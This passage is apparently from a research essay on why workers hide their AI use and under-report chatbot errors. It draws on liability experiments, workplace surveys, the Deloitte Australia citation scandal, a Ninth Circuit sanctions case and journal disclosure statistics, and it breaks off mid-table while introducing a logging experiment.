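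One juror had assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Splitting the AI's 15% proportionally among the others would have raised the user's share to 41%. Instead, the juror gave the user 45% and the victim 25%, and cut the company's share to 30%. Across all the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, the user's share rose noticeably in about half, and by more than a proportional split would produce in about a sixth. Blaming the chatbot may therefore protect the analyst less than it first seems to, although most jurors did not shift blame disproportionately to the user once they could no longer blame the AI.

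Doctors are a closer comparison because they often have to decide whether to accept a machine's answer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, involving a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

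The analyst is most like the radiologist whose AI was also wrong. If the five groups in the experiment were roughly equal in size, each had about 260 people, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The AI's mistake did not clearly make the radiologist look better or worse.

Some jurors also learned how often the AI wrongly passes a scan as normal. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, this information cut the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people often assume that AI gets everything right until somebody tells them otherwise. If managers think the same way, knowing how often chatbots invent figures would lead them to blame the analyst less. Error reports are one way to find out, but employees will be reluctant to write them as long as managers blame them for the errors.

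Evidence of checking can also reduce blame. In a follow-up experiment, nearly 75% of mock jurors found against a radiologist who had read a scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The AI was right in that experiment, and AJMC (2026), a health-care news outlet, notes that a second reading may not help when the AI has missed the problem. Still, an employee who checked a chatbot's answer and missed the error probably has an easier time reporting it than one who pasted the answer in without looking. The analyst is in the worse position, because looking for the source would have revealed that it didn't exist.

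Grayson Baird, another of the radiology researchers, points out that doctors who disagree with AI and turn out to be wrong can expect others to use the disagreement against them. This gives doctors a reason to keep quiet when they suspect, but aren't sure, that the AI has misread a scan.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found that people are fairly forgiving of doctors who follow AI advice. American adults read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

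| What the AI advised | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| A non-standard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

The 248 German doctors in the study gave broadly similar ratings to a doctor who followed the AI's unusual advice, with bad results, and to one who rejected such advice. But the study had no group in which the doctor worked without AI, so we can't tell how much blame the AI removed. The researchers also described the AI as the hospital's usual system. A doctor can point out that the hospital chose it, whereas the analyst chose to ask a chatbot herself.

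In all these experiments, strangers divided blame after the harm was known, and none of the researchers tested whether it mattered that the person had owned up. Wu and Jiao's results suggest that if the analyst herself blames the chatbot, it may sound like an excuse.

Some people also feel less responsible for AI output that they don't understand. One respondent to Wei and colleagues' small survey said this about AI-written code, and expected to be annoyed if it ever needed fixing. A person who feels this way will be less ashamed of an error, which lowers C, but will also get less relief from confessing it, which lowers B, so the effect on reporting could go either way.

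### Can somebody else report it?

If the client finds out that the market is half the size the analyst claimed, he can complain without risk to his own standing because he has nothing to admit. People who receive poor AI-generated work also have a strong reason to complain. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research in which 38% of desk workers had received such work, known as "workslop", and spent an estimated 3.4 hours a month dealing with it.

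A client's complaint is a poor substitute for an error report, though. The client may not know that AI was involved, so he can say that the figure is wrong but not why. The error may also have done some harm by then. A colleague who reviews the work might catch it earlier but keep quiet if the office blames people for mistakes, as Gold, Gronewold and Salterio's experiment with auditors suggests.

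Research on hospital software suggests that many AI errors would go unreported even if nobody looked down on AI users. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss doctors about electronic patient records, found that they preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors about problems rather than the IT department or the formal reporting system. The formal record missed many of the problems. Nobody thinks a doctor lazy for using electronic records, so a disclosure penalty can't have been among the doctors' reasons.

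Staff may also not realise that a device was involved in harm to a patient. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a plan for a review of such reports, gives this as one reason people under-report harm from medical devices, along with not knowing how to report it and a general habit of not reporting. AI could make a device's role harder to recognise. If a doctor overlooks a tumour after an AI system has passed the scan as normal, nobody may realise that the AI contributed.

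Some AI errors go unreported because people simply fix them. Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports a survey in which AI saved workers roughly 11 hours a week, but they spent more than six hours checking its output, correcting mistakes and rerunning prompts. Quartz reports that in a survey of 3,200 employees by the software company Workday, correcting and rewriting AI output took up about 37% of the time AI had saved. Many of the corrected errors are near misses, and people who fix several a day won't write a report about each one, even if they have a kind manager.

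This makes it hard to tell from existing records whether people report AI errors less often than other errors. *From model failure to system harm* points out that counts of medical AI incidents lack reliable figures for how much people used the systems, and that investigators often can't isolate the AI's contribution. Suppose hospital staff made 400 errors that didn't involve AI and reported 200 of them. If the hospital's log also contains 10 AI errors, staff may have made 20 and reported half, the same rate as for other errors, or made 100 and reported only a tenth.

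### Do employees feel safe reporting AI problems?

The most direct figures come from a survey by Writer, which sells AI software to large companies. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees surveyed had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten felt unsafe raising harmful or unethical AI behaviour with their company because they feared it would retaliate.

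HRreview describes the respondents as British, but Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) says they came from the US, the UK, France, Germany and Australia. Between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees who used AI at work in non-technical jobs. Writer sells its software partly as a way for companies to control how staff use AI, so it benefits from alarming figures about companies that lack such control.

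The figures also don't measure how many people kept quiet about a real problem. If seeing dangerous output and feeling unsafe reporting it were unrelated, about 8% of employees would have experienced both, but the true share could be anywhere from almost none to 28%.

The highlights that Writer has published don't show that people are more afraid of reporting AI errors than other errors, because they include no comparable figure for problems without AI. In the survey of nurses in Jeddah, 52% would rather not report a medication error than look incompetent, so three in ten seems fairly ordinary.

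Executives were much more confident. According to HRreview, 90% of them believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. They could be right about employees in general even if three in ten feel unsafe, but executives who believe employees are comfortable have little reason to look for the reports that those 30% aren't making.

Leaders may also be misled by their own experience. HCAMag's *Fear of failure holding back AI innovation* describes a poll of 500 business leaders by the IT company Infosys and MIT Technology Review Insights. In the poll, 73% felt safe giving honest feedback at work, but 22% had hesitated to lead an AI project because they feared failure or a backlash. The poll's organisers remark that a failed AI project can damage someone's reputation without any formal punishment if promotions go only to people with a record of successes. An employee in such a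 firm can face a high C even if nobody there blames anyone.

Psychological safety might affect how many AI errors people make as well as how many they report. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Safety First*, surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm, 56% of whom used AI. Employees who felt safer were more likely to use AI, but among users, safety did not predict how often or for how long they had used it. The survey did not cover error reports. If feeling safe encourages people to try AI, though, the manager of a team that feels safe will probably see more reported AI errors, both because the team is more willing to report them, which is good, and because it makes more of them.

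### When the boss wants AI to succeed

Many managers now demand AI use, whereas the double-admission argument depends on their disapproving of it. In Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't adopt AI, and 77% said that those who refuse to become proficient would not be considered for promotion. *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026), from SHRM, a professional body for human-resources staff, reports that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers felt pressure to use AI. Where managers demand AI use, an analyst loses nothing by mentioning the chatbot, but reporting its mistake could make her look opposed to AI. HRreview says that Writer's report gave a similar warning.

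Managers who expect AI to save time can make this worse. According to CIO Dive, more than half of the workers surveyed by the software company WalkMe said that, because of AI, their manager or team now wanted them to do more in the same amount of time. If the analyst now has one day to write a report that used to take four, asking her manager for another day to check the chatbot's figures means admitting that the new deadline doesn't work.

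Hale reported that some employees lie about how much AI has helped them. Other surveys give a rough idea of how common this is, although they ask about slightly different things. TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI* describes a survey by the recruitment firm Howdy.com in which one in six employees said they pretended to use AI. In WalkMe's survey of 2,037 US workers, 28% had pretended to know about AI in meetings, down from 45% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit*). None of these surveys shows that the same people hide AI's mistakes.

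Some employees may overstate their time savings without meaning to. Paul Leonardi, one of the researchers behind the survey in the Miami Herald, says that most people don't realise how much time they spend getting the savings they report. An employee who has forgotten the hours spent correcting errors won't mention the errors either.

The best evidence on how employees respond to pressure comes from a large medical-device company in China. Gong, Hou and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2026) had access to every question employees typed into the company's AI assistant. In the first month, only 14.8% of employees used it. The company then ordered about 5,000 of them to submit at least 200 queries a month and fined those who repeatedly fell short about 2% of an average month's pay.

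Employees met the target, but often without doing more work with AI. Of those who used the assistant, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220. About 31% of all queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work, and activity surged towards the end of each month.

After three months, head office halved the target, but branches adopted the change at different times. Gong and colleagues could therefore compare employees under the lower target with employees still under the old one in the same month. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Monthly sales among the sales staff rose by 7%.

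The researchers didn't study error reports, but padded queries would distort estimates of how often AI fails. Suppose a firm records 1,000 queries and 20 errors, an error rate of 2%. If 310 of the queries were padding, the rate for real work would be 20 in 690, or 2.9%. The firm would underestimate its AI's error rate even if employees had reported every error.

Head office did lower the target after branches passed on employees' complaints that it took too much time. But the employees were complaining about the target, not admitting mistakes, and no single employee had to sign the complaint. That is much easier than telling head office that they gave a customer a wrong answer from the assistant.

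Some employees have the opposite motive. In Writer's survey, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports that some had tampered with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. These employees might exaggerate AI failures rather than hide them. They also make honest reports riskier. Writer found that 76% of executives saw sabotage as a serious threat, and an executive watching for saboteurs may treat the analyst's report as an attack on the AI programme.

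### The missing experiment

No published study seems to measure both a disclosure penalty and error reporting among the same people. In Almog's study, raters penalised AI use, but the workers had no errors to report. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use* (2026) found that students who felt psychologically safe were more willing to disclose AI use and those who feared judgement were less willing, but it did not examine mistakes. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* argues that hiding AI use makes silence about it normal and weakens an organisation's ability to detect errors, a claim that needs testing.

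To test whether AI errors are less likely to be reported, researchers could hire freelancers to write a short market report for a manager who will decide whom to rehire. They would randomly give each freelancer either a chatbot or a market database, both of which would supply the same false figure. They would also randomly assign each freelancer a manager who had marked people down for using AI in an earlier round, or one who hadn't but was otherwise about as strict. The freelancers would see those earlier ratings. A day after submitting the report, they would all receive official statistics that contradict the figure, a form for corrections, and an optional box for saying where the figure came from.

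The researchers would count how many freelancers corrected the figure and how many of those named its source truthfully. Because they had planted the error, they would know exactly how many people had something to report. They would also ask managers to rate identical corrections that blamed the chatbot, blamed the database or gave no source. Their ratings would measure C and D on the same scale and show whether they add together.

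| Source of the false figure | Manager marks down AI users | Manager doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Fewer corrections, or corrections that leave out the chatbot | About as many corrections as with the database, or more if the chatbot takes the blame |
| Database | The usual number of corrections | The usual number of corrections |

If a disclosure penalty suppresses error reports, the strict manager should reduce corrections among the chatbot users but not among the database users. If half of the freelancers in three of the groups corrected the figure but only 40% in the fourth did, the experiment would need about 770 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

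Freelancers who work for a manager for two days have less to lose than the analyst does. A firm could learn more about its own staff by having independent reviewers look for errors in a random sample of finished work, some of it AI-assisted, and then checking which errors anyone had reported. This would show whether employees report AI errors less often than other errors, but the firm would need the experiment, or a similar one, to find out why.

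## What can overseers no longer do when AI use is hidden?

When AI use is hidden, overseers who find an error can still correct it, but they won't know what other faults to look for in the same work, which other work to check, whom to tell, or how often AI-assisted work goes wrong.

### Looking for the right faults

People and chatbots tend to make different mistakes. An analyst working from a handbook may misread a table, and her manager can catch this by checking the same table. A chatbot may give her a figure that has no source, or cite a real source that doesn't support it. AI-written code can look tidy and run without errors but give wrong answers in unusual cases, so a reviewer who knows AI wrote it has a reason to test those cases.

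In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described the typical faults in AI legal research. *Fabrications* are cases or quotations that don't exist, and anyone can find them by looking them up. *Inaccuracies* are real cases that don't support the lawyer's point, and finding them requires reading the case. The court thinks inaccuracies may be more dangerous because lawyers and judges are more likely to miss them. Common ones include presenting the losing side's argument as the court's decision and ignoring which courts outrank others. In a 2024 test, two legal research tools gave fabricated or inaccurate answers to 17% and 33% of questions. Those rates have probably fallen, but a checker who knows that AI helped with a brief can still use these typical faults to decide where to look.

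In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the rules and software it uses to penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The department agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the software's code. Without telling the department, Deloitte's team also used ChatGPT and the firm's own chatbot, MyAssist, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations.

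On 1 July 2025, three days before the date of the final report, an official sent Deloitte a dozen initial corrections to the draft. All of them concerned broken links or page numbers, according to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The draft probably already contained references to works that don't exist, since Deloitte had used AI on the citations in earlier drafts. But an official who assumes a consultant typed the references has little reason to look up each one.

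On 22 August, a journalist who had heard from a welfare academic asked about two books in the references that the legal scholar named as their author had not written. Deloitte proposed to reply that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". Five days later, the journalist pointed out that the report also quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, which has no such paragraphs.

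Officials also checked the references one by one and marked more than 40 entries in the final report for review, though some had only minor faults, such as a wrong date. Even then, they flagged the same wrong report number in three footnotes but passed it in two others.

Deloitte suggested real works to replace some of the invented ones. In place of a non-existent article on social security law, it offered a real article by the same scholar about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. Substituting the nearest real title is reasonable if somebody has garbled a reference to a real source. If a chatbot made up the reference, there may never have been a source, and the officials need to ask whether the claim in the text is true.

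On 2 September, Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that AI tools had caused the errors and that the employment department knew this. The employment department replied on 8 September that nobody had told it. It demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587, which according to the Australian Greens (2025) was less than a quarter of the A$440,000 contract. In its apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed the proper review and oversight processes.

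Deloitte had delivered a corrected report on 26 September. In its letter listing the changes, it mentioned adding a note about the code-analysis tool, which the department had approved, but not one about the tools that had produced the false citations. The department's page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), lists further corrections in February 2026.

The case is weak evidence about social penalties because the letters don't explain why the team kept quiet. It does show that a client can know that AI was used in a project without knowing which parts to check. The department knew about the code analysis but had no warning about the footnotes.

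Few managers have time to check every claim in a report, so knowing that a chatbot was used helps them decide what to check first. A manager who did check every claim arguably wouldn't need to know, because they would find a false figure wherever it came from. The Ninth Circuit takes roughly this view of lawyers, who must read every case they cite, whether a chatbot or a person drafted the brief.

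### Finding other work with the same fault

Mike Singh Sethi, one of the lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche*, filed a brief in an asylum case that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not point this out. Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the problem while preparing for the hearing. Sethi then told the court that the citations were typographical errors and offered two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*, but they did not support the points he needed them for.

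At the hearing on 20 October 2025, the judges asked Rounds whether AI had produced the errors. He denied three times that anyone had used it, then conceded a few minutes later that it was possible. He also revealed that the brief's author was not yet licensed to practise law and that no lawyer at the firm had read the cases it cited.

The judges identified two other pending cases in which Sethi had filed similar briefs. Together, those briefs cited five cases that don't exist, including "Eduardo v. Garland" again. If the firm had named AI as the likely source when it first corrected the asylum brief, everyone would have had a much better reason to check its other briefs than a typing mistake would give them.

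Sethi and Rounds eventually accepted that AI had probably caused the errors. On 3 June 2026, the court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also ordered them to send its decision to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case, so that others could check for the same fault. For two years, their firm must state in every filing, under penalty of perjury, whether it used AI and which tool.

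The court stressed that it was not punishing the use of AI. It would have considered lighter sanctions if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. In terms of the decision rule for reporting mistakes, the judges were trying to make C, the blame for owning up, much smaller than F, the penalty for being caught.

Lawyers may not get that message. The legal news service Mealey's reported that another lawyer, in Georgia, first denied using AI and then had to pay $8,000 for fake citations and misstated authorities. The headline was *Judge Imposes $8,000 Sanction Against Attorney For Use Of AI* (2026). A lawyer who reads only the headline will conclude that admitting AI use is expensive.

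In the asylum case, Sethi and Rounds say their firm banned generative AI, so whoever used it had a good reason to hide it from them. Fear of looking lazy is therefore not an obvious cause of the silence in this case either.

When staff hide their AI use, a manager can no longer limit a check to the documents made with AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that the analyst's firm produces 1,000 documents a year, 400 of them with AI, and that 20 of those 400 contain errors. If staff disclose all their AI use, a manager who learns that a chatbot has invented a figure can check the 400 documents and find all 20 faulty ones. If they disclose it in only 172 documents, and only 4 of the 20 faulty ones are among them, he will check 172 and find 4. To find the other 16, he would have to check the remaining 828.

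*Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, a news story from December 2025, reports that Australia's Department of Finance was by then checking Deloitte's work for the rest of the public service.

### Telling the supplier

The people who build or run an AI tool need to know what the user typed and what the tool returned. Deloitte gave the Department of Finance some of this detail. Its team had given the tools a full list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to complete the citations in a set style. A chatbot asked to complete a citation may fill the gaps with plausible but false details. Knowing this, Deloitte could tell staff to ask only for formatting, or change MyAssist so that it marks gaps instead of filling them. Someone who heard only that a few titles didn't match would have no reason to consider either remedy.

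Even in this account, Deloitte did not tell the Department of Finance which tool had introduced which error, information a supplier would want. MyAssist ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the team had also used ChatGPT.

One more report of a well-known fault adds little. Suppliers have known for years, for instance, that chatbots invent sources. They can learn more from reports of faults that are new or peculiar to one tool, for example if an update makes it confuse euros with dollars in financial tables.

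There is some evidence that many workplace AI failures begin with the design of the tool. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to sort 1,256 incidents from a public database and found that 286 had happened at work. They also asked 202 workers which traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, such as being practical or imaginative. GPT-5 then judged from news reports whether the AI in each incident had shown the opposite of the trait workers wanted, and whether the incident would have happened without that mismatch.

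By this method, about 83% of the workplace incidents that the researchers could match to a task came from a mismatch between the tool and what workers wanted. Workers often wanted a precise system and got a basic one. In legal work, the mismatched system was typically an imaginative one, which fits the invented court cases. The researchers attributed about three-quarters of the mismatches to developers.

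The 83% figure is less impressive than it sounds because nearly any false output will look imprecise to someone who wanted precision, which makes mismatches easy to find. The researchers blamed developers when 197 developers in a separate survey preferred a different trait from the workers, but those developers had not necessarily built the tools in the incidents. Most of the incidents came from the news, so somebody had already found out about the AI. If people hide AI use more often after some kinds of failure than others, the database will give suppliers a distorted picture of what goes wrong.

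### Working out how often AI fails

Hidden AI use also distorts the error rates the firm calculates from its 1,000 documents. The true rates are 5% with AI (20 of 400) and 2% without it (12 of 600). Suppose the firm eventually learns of all 32 errors, perhaps because clients complain, but treats every document that doesn't mention AI as unaided work.

| AI-assisted documents that staff disclose | Apparent error rate with AI | Apparent error rate without AI |
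|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 5% | 2% |
| 172, with errors making no difference | 5% | 2.8% |
| 172, including only 4 of the 20 faulty ones | 2.3% (4 of 172) | 3.4% (28 of 828) |
| 172, including 14 of the 20 faulty ones | 8.1% (14 of 172) | 2.2% (18 of 828) |

If staff are equally likely to disclose AI use whether or not a document has errors, they disclose 43% of the faulty AI documents, the same share as for all AI documents. The measured error rate for AI work is then correct. The rate for unaided work is too high because it includes errors from hidden AI use, so the measured gap between the two is 2.2 percentage points instead of 3.

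The damage is much worse when staff are less likely to disclose AI use in faulty documents. The apparent rate for AI is then

true rate × (share of faulty AI documents disclosed ÷ share of all AI documents disclosed) = 5% × (20% ÷ 43%) = 2.3%.

AI-assisted work looks safer than unaided work whenever staff disclose AI use in five or fewer of the 20 faulty AI-assisted documents, although it is two and a half times as likely to be faulty. A manager who believed the figures might tell everyone to use AI for everything, expecting about 23 faulty documents per 1,000. If the new AI-assisted work failed as often as the old, there would be 50, up from 32.

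The bias can also go the other way. Employees who discover a mistake may want to mention the chatbot if they expect that to reduce their own blame. If they disclosed AI use in 14 of the 20 faulty documents, AI would appear to fail 8.1% of the time, and the manager might ban a tool that was worth keeping.

Nobody has measured how errors affect disclosure, so it isn't clear which bias is more common. The overall figure of 43% is at least realistic, since 47% of the workers in Novorésumé's survey said they were fully open about using AI. But a firm can't estimate its own AI error rate just by asking staff how open they are in general, because it also needs to know whether they are as open about the documents that contained errors.

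### When a label misleads reviewers

Telling reviewers that AI drafted a document doesn't guarantee that they will check it better. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for Boston University and the consulting firm BCG. About a week later, they gave the managers 20 minutes to find planted errors in five job descriptions or budget documents. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool, others that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had drafted them, and others that a human employee named Alex had. The results cover 813 people, excluding those who failed an attention check.

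On average, the descriptions made no detectable difference. The researchers scored managers from 0 to 1, based on how many errors they found and how many of their corrections were right. Managers who thought they had used an AI tool scored 0.48, and those who thought Alex had written the drafts scored almost exactly the same. So simply knowing that AI had produced a document did not help managers find more of its errors. Reviewers in Microsoft's code-review experiment also left about as many comments on AI-labelled code as on other code. Neither group had instructions to look for the faults that AI typically makes, and the planted errors may not have been of that kind.

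The AI employee did make a difference to the 23% of surveyed managers who said their own firms put AI agents on their organisation charts. These managers scored about 0.07 lower when ALEX-3 had supposedly written the drafts than when they had supposedly used an AI tool, a drop of 16% from an average of 0.44. They also took about 9 percentage points less responsibility for the documents and gave the AI 8 points more. Their scores showed no such drop when the drafts supposedly came from Alex.

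BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) makes the result sound much broader. It reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was presented as an employee, and mentions a study of more than 1,200 managers, but omits that the effect appeared only in a minority of them. If 23% of the 813 also worked at firms with AI agents on their org charts, only about 60 such managers saw each description, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The researchers found that managers' own AI use, industry and firm size did not explain the pattern.

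The managers who thought ALEX-3 had written the drafts were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for a second review, even though an unnecessary request cost them part of their reward. Matthew Kropp of BCG calls this "passing the buck" in Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026). That seems a little harsh, because someone who has checked a document badly ought to ask for help. But a second reviewer who also assumes that ALEX-3 is responsible may not check it any better.

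The wording of a disclosure may therefore matter. If the analyst tells her manager that she drafted the report with a chatbot and takes responsibility for its figures, he knows whom to ask about the sources. If the cover page names ALEX-3 as the author, he may feel that any mistakes are somebody else's responsibility. Wiles and colleagues suggest that firms name a person responsible for each AI agent's work and set standards for reviewing it.

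Their experiment can't show whether a misleading label is worse than no label, because every manager in it read some account of who or what had written the documents. The analyst's client, by contrast, received a report that didn't mention a chatbot.

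## Would compulsory disclosure or automatic logging solve the problem?

Compulsory disclosure and automatic logging probably wouldn't solve the problem on their own. Most scientific papers seem to include nothing about AI use, even in journals that require disclosure. Logs are harder to avoid, but in the best experiment on them, workers relied on AI less and made more mistakes when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. The results might be better if the evaluator never saw the record, but hardly anyone has tested that.

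### What happens when journals require disclosure

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy by January 2025, and nearly all of these policies required authors to disclose AI use. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers then showed signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it. AI text also spread as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

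The 40-to-1 ratio overstates how many authors broke a rule. He and Bu estimated AI use from word patterns across large groups of papers, so they can't tell whether a chatbot wrote whole passages or only corrected the grammar. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes an exemption for copy-editing as an emerging standard, so many authors who didn't disclose AI use may have done nothing wrong. Bradford reports in The Scientist that one critic thinks publishers should drop exemptions for "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends.

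Disclosure rates are also low at publishers that ask every author directly about AI use. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, counted disclosures in 25,114 papers submitted to BMJ Group's medical journals in 2024, after the publisher had made disclosure compulsory. Only 5.7% disclosed any AI use, although 50 to 76% of researchers in surveys say they use AI in their research. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the surveys cover any use of AI in research, not its use in a particular paper. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found a rate of 2.7% at the JAMA Network's medical journals, though it rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

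The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) has better evidence because it ran a detector on its own submissions. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that the detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. It flagged only 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT's release, so false alarms can't explain much of the 23%. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a report in Nature that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although AACR required disclosure.

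Detectors also miss some AI use that authors admit. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), fifteen of 7,251 medical articles disclosed AI help with the writing, but the detector flagged only six of those. It flagged another 189 articles that did not disclose any AI help.

Computer scientists disclose far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large AI conference, and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. The high rate could be because computer scientists know AI well, or because ICLR encouraged authors to put the disclosure in a separate section. If most authors disclose, disclosure no longer singles anyone out, which is a good argument for requiring it.

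But a high rate doesn't guarantee useful disclosures. At ICLR, 96.5% of disclosures mentioned editing the text, but only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which researchers thought was the most important use to disclose. Mohapatra and Pruthi also found 95 submissions, with no shared authors, that used the same statement word for word, claiming that AI had played no part in the ideas, methods or analysis. A detector classified that statement as AI-written.

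### Why do people ignore the rules?

Fear of looking bad is one possible reason authors don't disclose AI use. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) gives this explanation in its headline, but He and Bu never asked authors why they hadn't disclosed. They suggest that authors may fear harsher reviews, but also that authors may not know the rules or that the rules are vague. Evanko and Di Natale found that journals more often rejected papers with AI text before peer review. However, most of those authors probably hadn't disclosed anything, and weaker papers may contain more AI text.

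Some authors may also forget what AI contributed. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had worked with AI often couldn't say a week later which ideas were their own. The paper introduces a form that asks authors about their AI use question by question and then drafts the disclosure statement. In a test with 31 authors, the form produced longer and more complete statements, and the authors felt no less comfortable with them. This is an easy improvement, but it helps only people willing to fill in the form.

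A disclosure rule can raise the penalty for hiding AI use, but it doesn't remove the penalty for admitting it. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowers trust even when it is mandatory. In the earlier example, the analyst lost 10 points of trust if she disclosed her AI use and 15 if she was exposed, so silence was the better choice when the chance of exposure was below two in three. If the firm punishes undisclosed use by the equivalent of another 15 points, the threshold falls to 10/30, or one in three. But if only one hidden use in a hundred is discovered, the punishment would have to exceed 985 points to make disclosure the better choice.

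A disclosure rule can also discourage people who break it from reporting errors. With the earlier illustrative values, an analyst who has hidden her AI use reports the false figure if she thinks the chance of discovery is above 6/13, or 0.46. If she has also broken a disclosure rule, and this adds 3 to both the penalty for confessing and the penalty for being caught, the threshold rises to 9/16, or 0.56. For an analyst who obeyed the rule and has only the wrong figure to confess, it is still 0.4. So whether the rule leads to more error reports depends on how many people obey it and whether the firm protects those who come forward late.

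### Freelancers and their clients' policies

*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* shows how workers interpret such rules. Researchers interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100 freelancers and 145 clients, and then showed some of the clients' AI policies to 100 more freelancers. The most common practice among the interviewees, reported by 16 of them, was to disclose AI use only if the client asked. In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to disclose it without being asked, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would.

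Most freelancers stayed silent because they thought bringing up AI would be awkward, like telling the boss which program they use for email, and not because they were afraid. A protected reporting system would do little for them, but a client could ask whether they used AI.

When a policy banned AI, clients expected anyone who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often reasoned that this would only prove their misconduct. When a policy allowed AI for some tasks, most clients thought disclosure unnecessary, but about half of the freelancers thought they would have to disclose their use without being asked. These policies would therefore produce the most disclosure where clients cared least about it, though the freelancers were only predicting their own behaviour.

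Clients and freelancers also understood the wording of the policies differently. Clients tended to treat research as a major task if it fed into something important, such as a client report, while freelancers tended to call it minor if they used AI to get feedback on their own work. If the analyst's client allowed AI for "minor tasks", she could ask a chatbot how big the market is and honestly believe she had followed the policy. Freelancers who had previously worked under explicit policies interpreted new ones more accurately, so some of this confusion may fade with experience.

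### What happens when the evaluator can see the log?

Automatic logging records what a worker asked and what the AI answered, so whoever finds an error later can trace it without relying on anyone's honesty or memory. With such a log, West Midlands Police might have learned where the invented football match came from before its chief constable first answered questions about it.

David Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* tested how logging affects the people it records. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and analysed the results of 449. He paid each of them $10 to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "dog" or "truck". After each answer they saw an AI recommendation, which was right 85% of the time, and could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. A human-resources specialist would then score them, and Almog told them that 30% would get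 an offer to do the task again for double the pay.

Almog randomly divided the freelancers into three groups. The first group's specialist would see only how many answers were correct. The second group's specialist would also see how often each person had switched to the AI's answer. The third group's specialist saw the same information as the second's, but Almog also assured her that all the workers had strong records on the platform, and told the workers he had done so.

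| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
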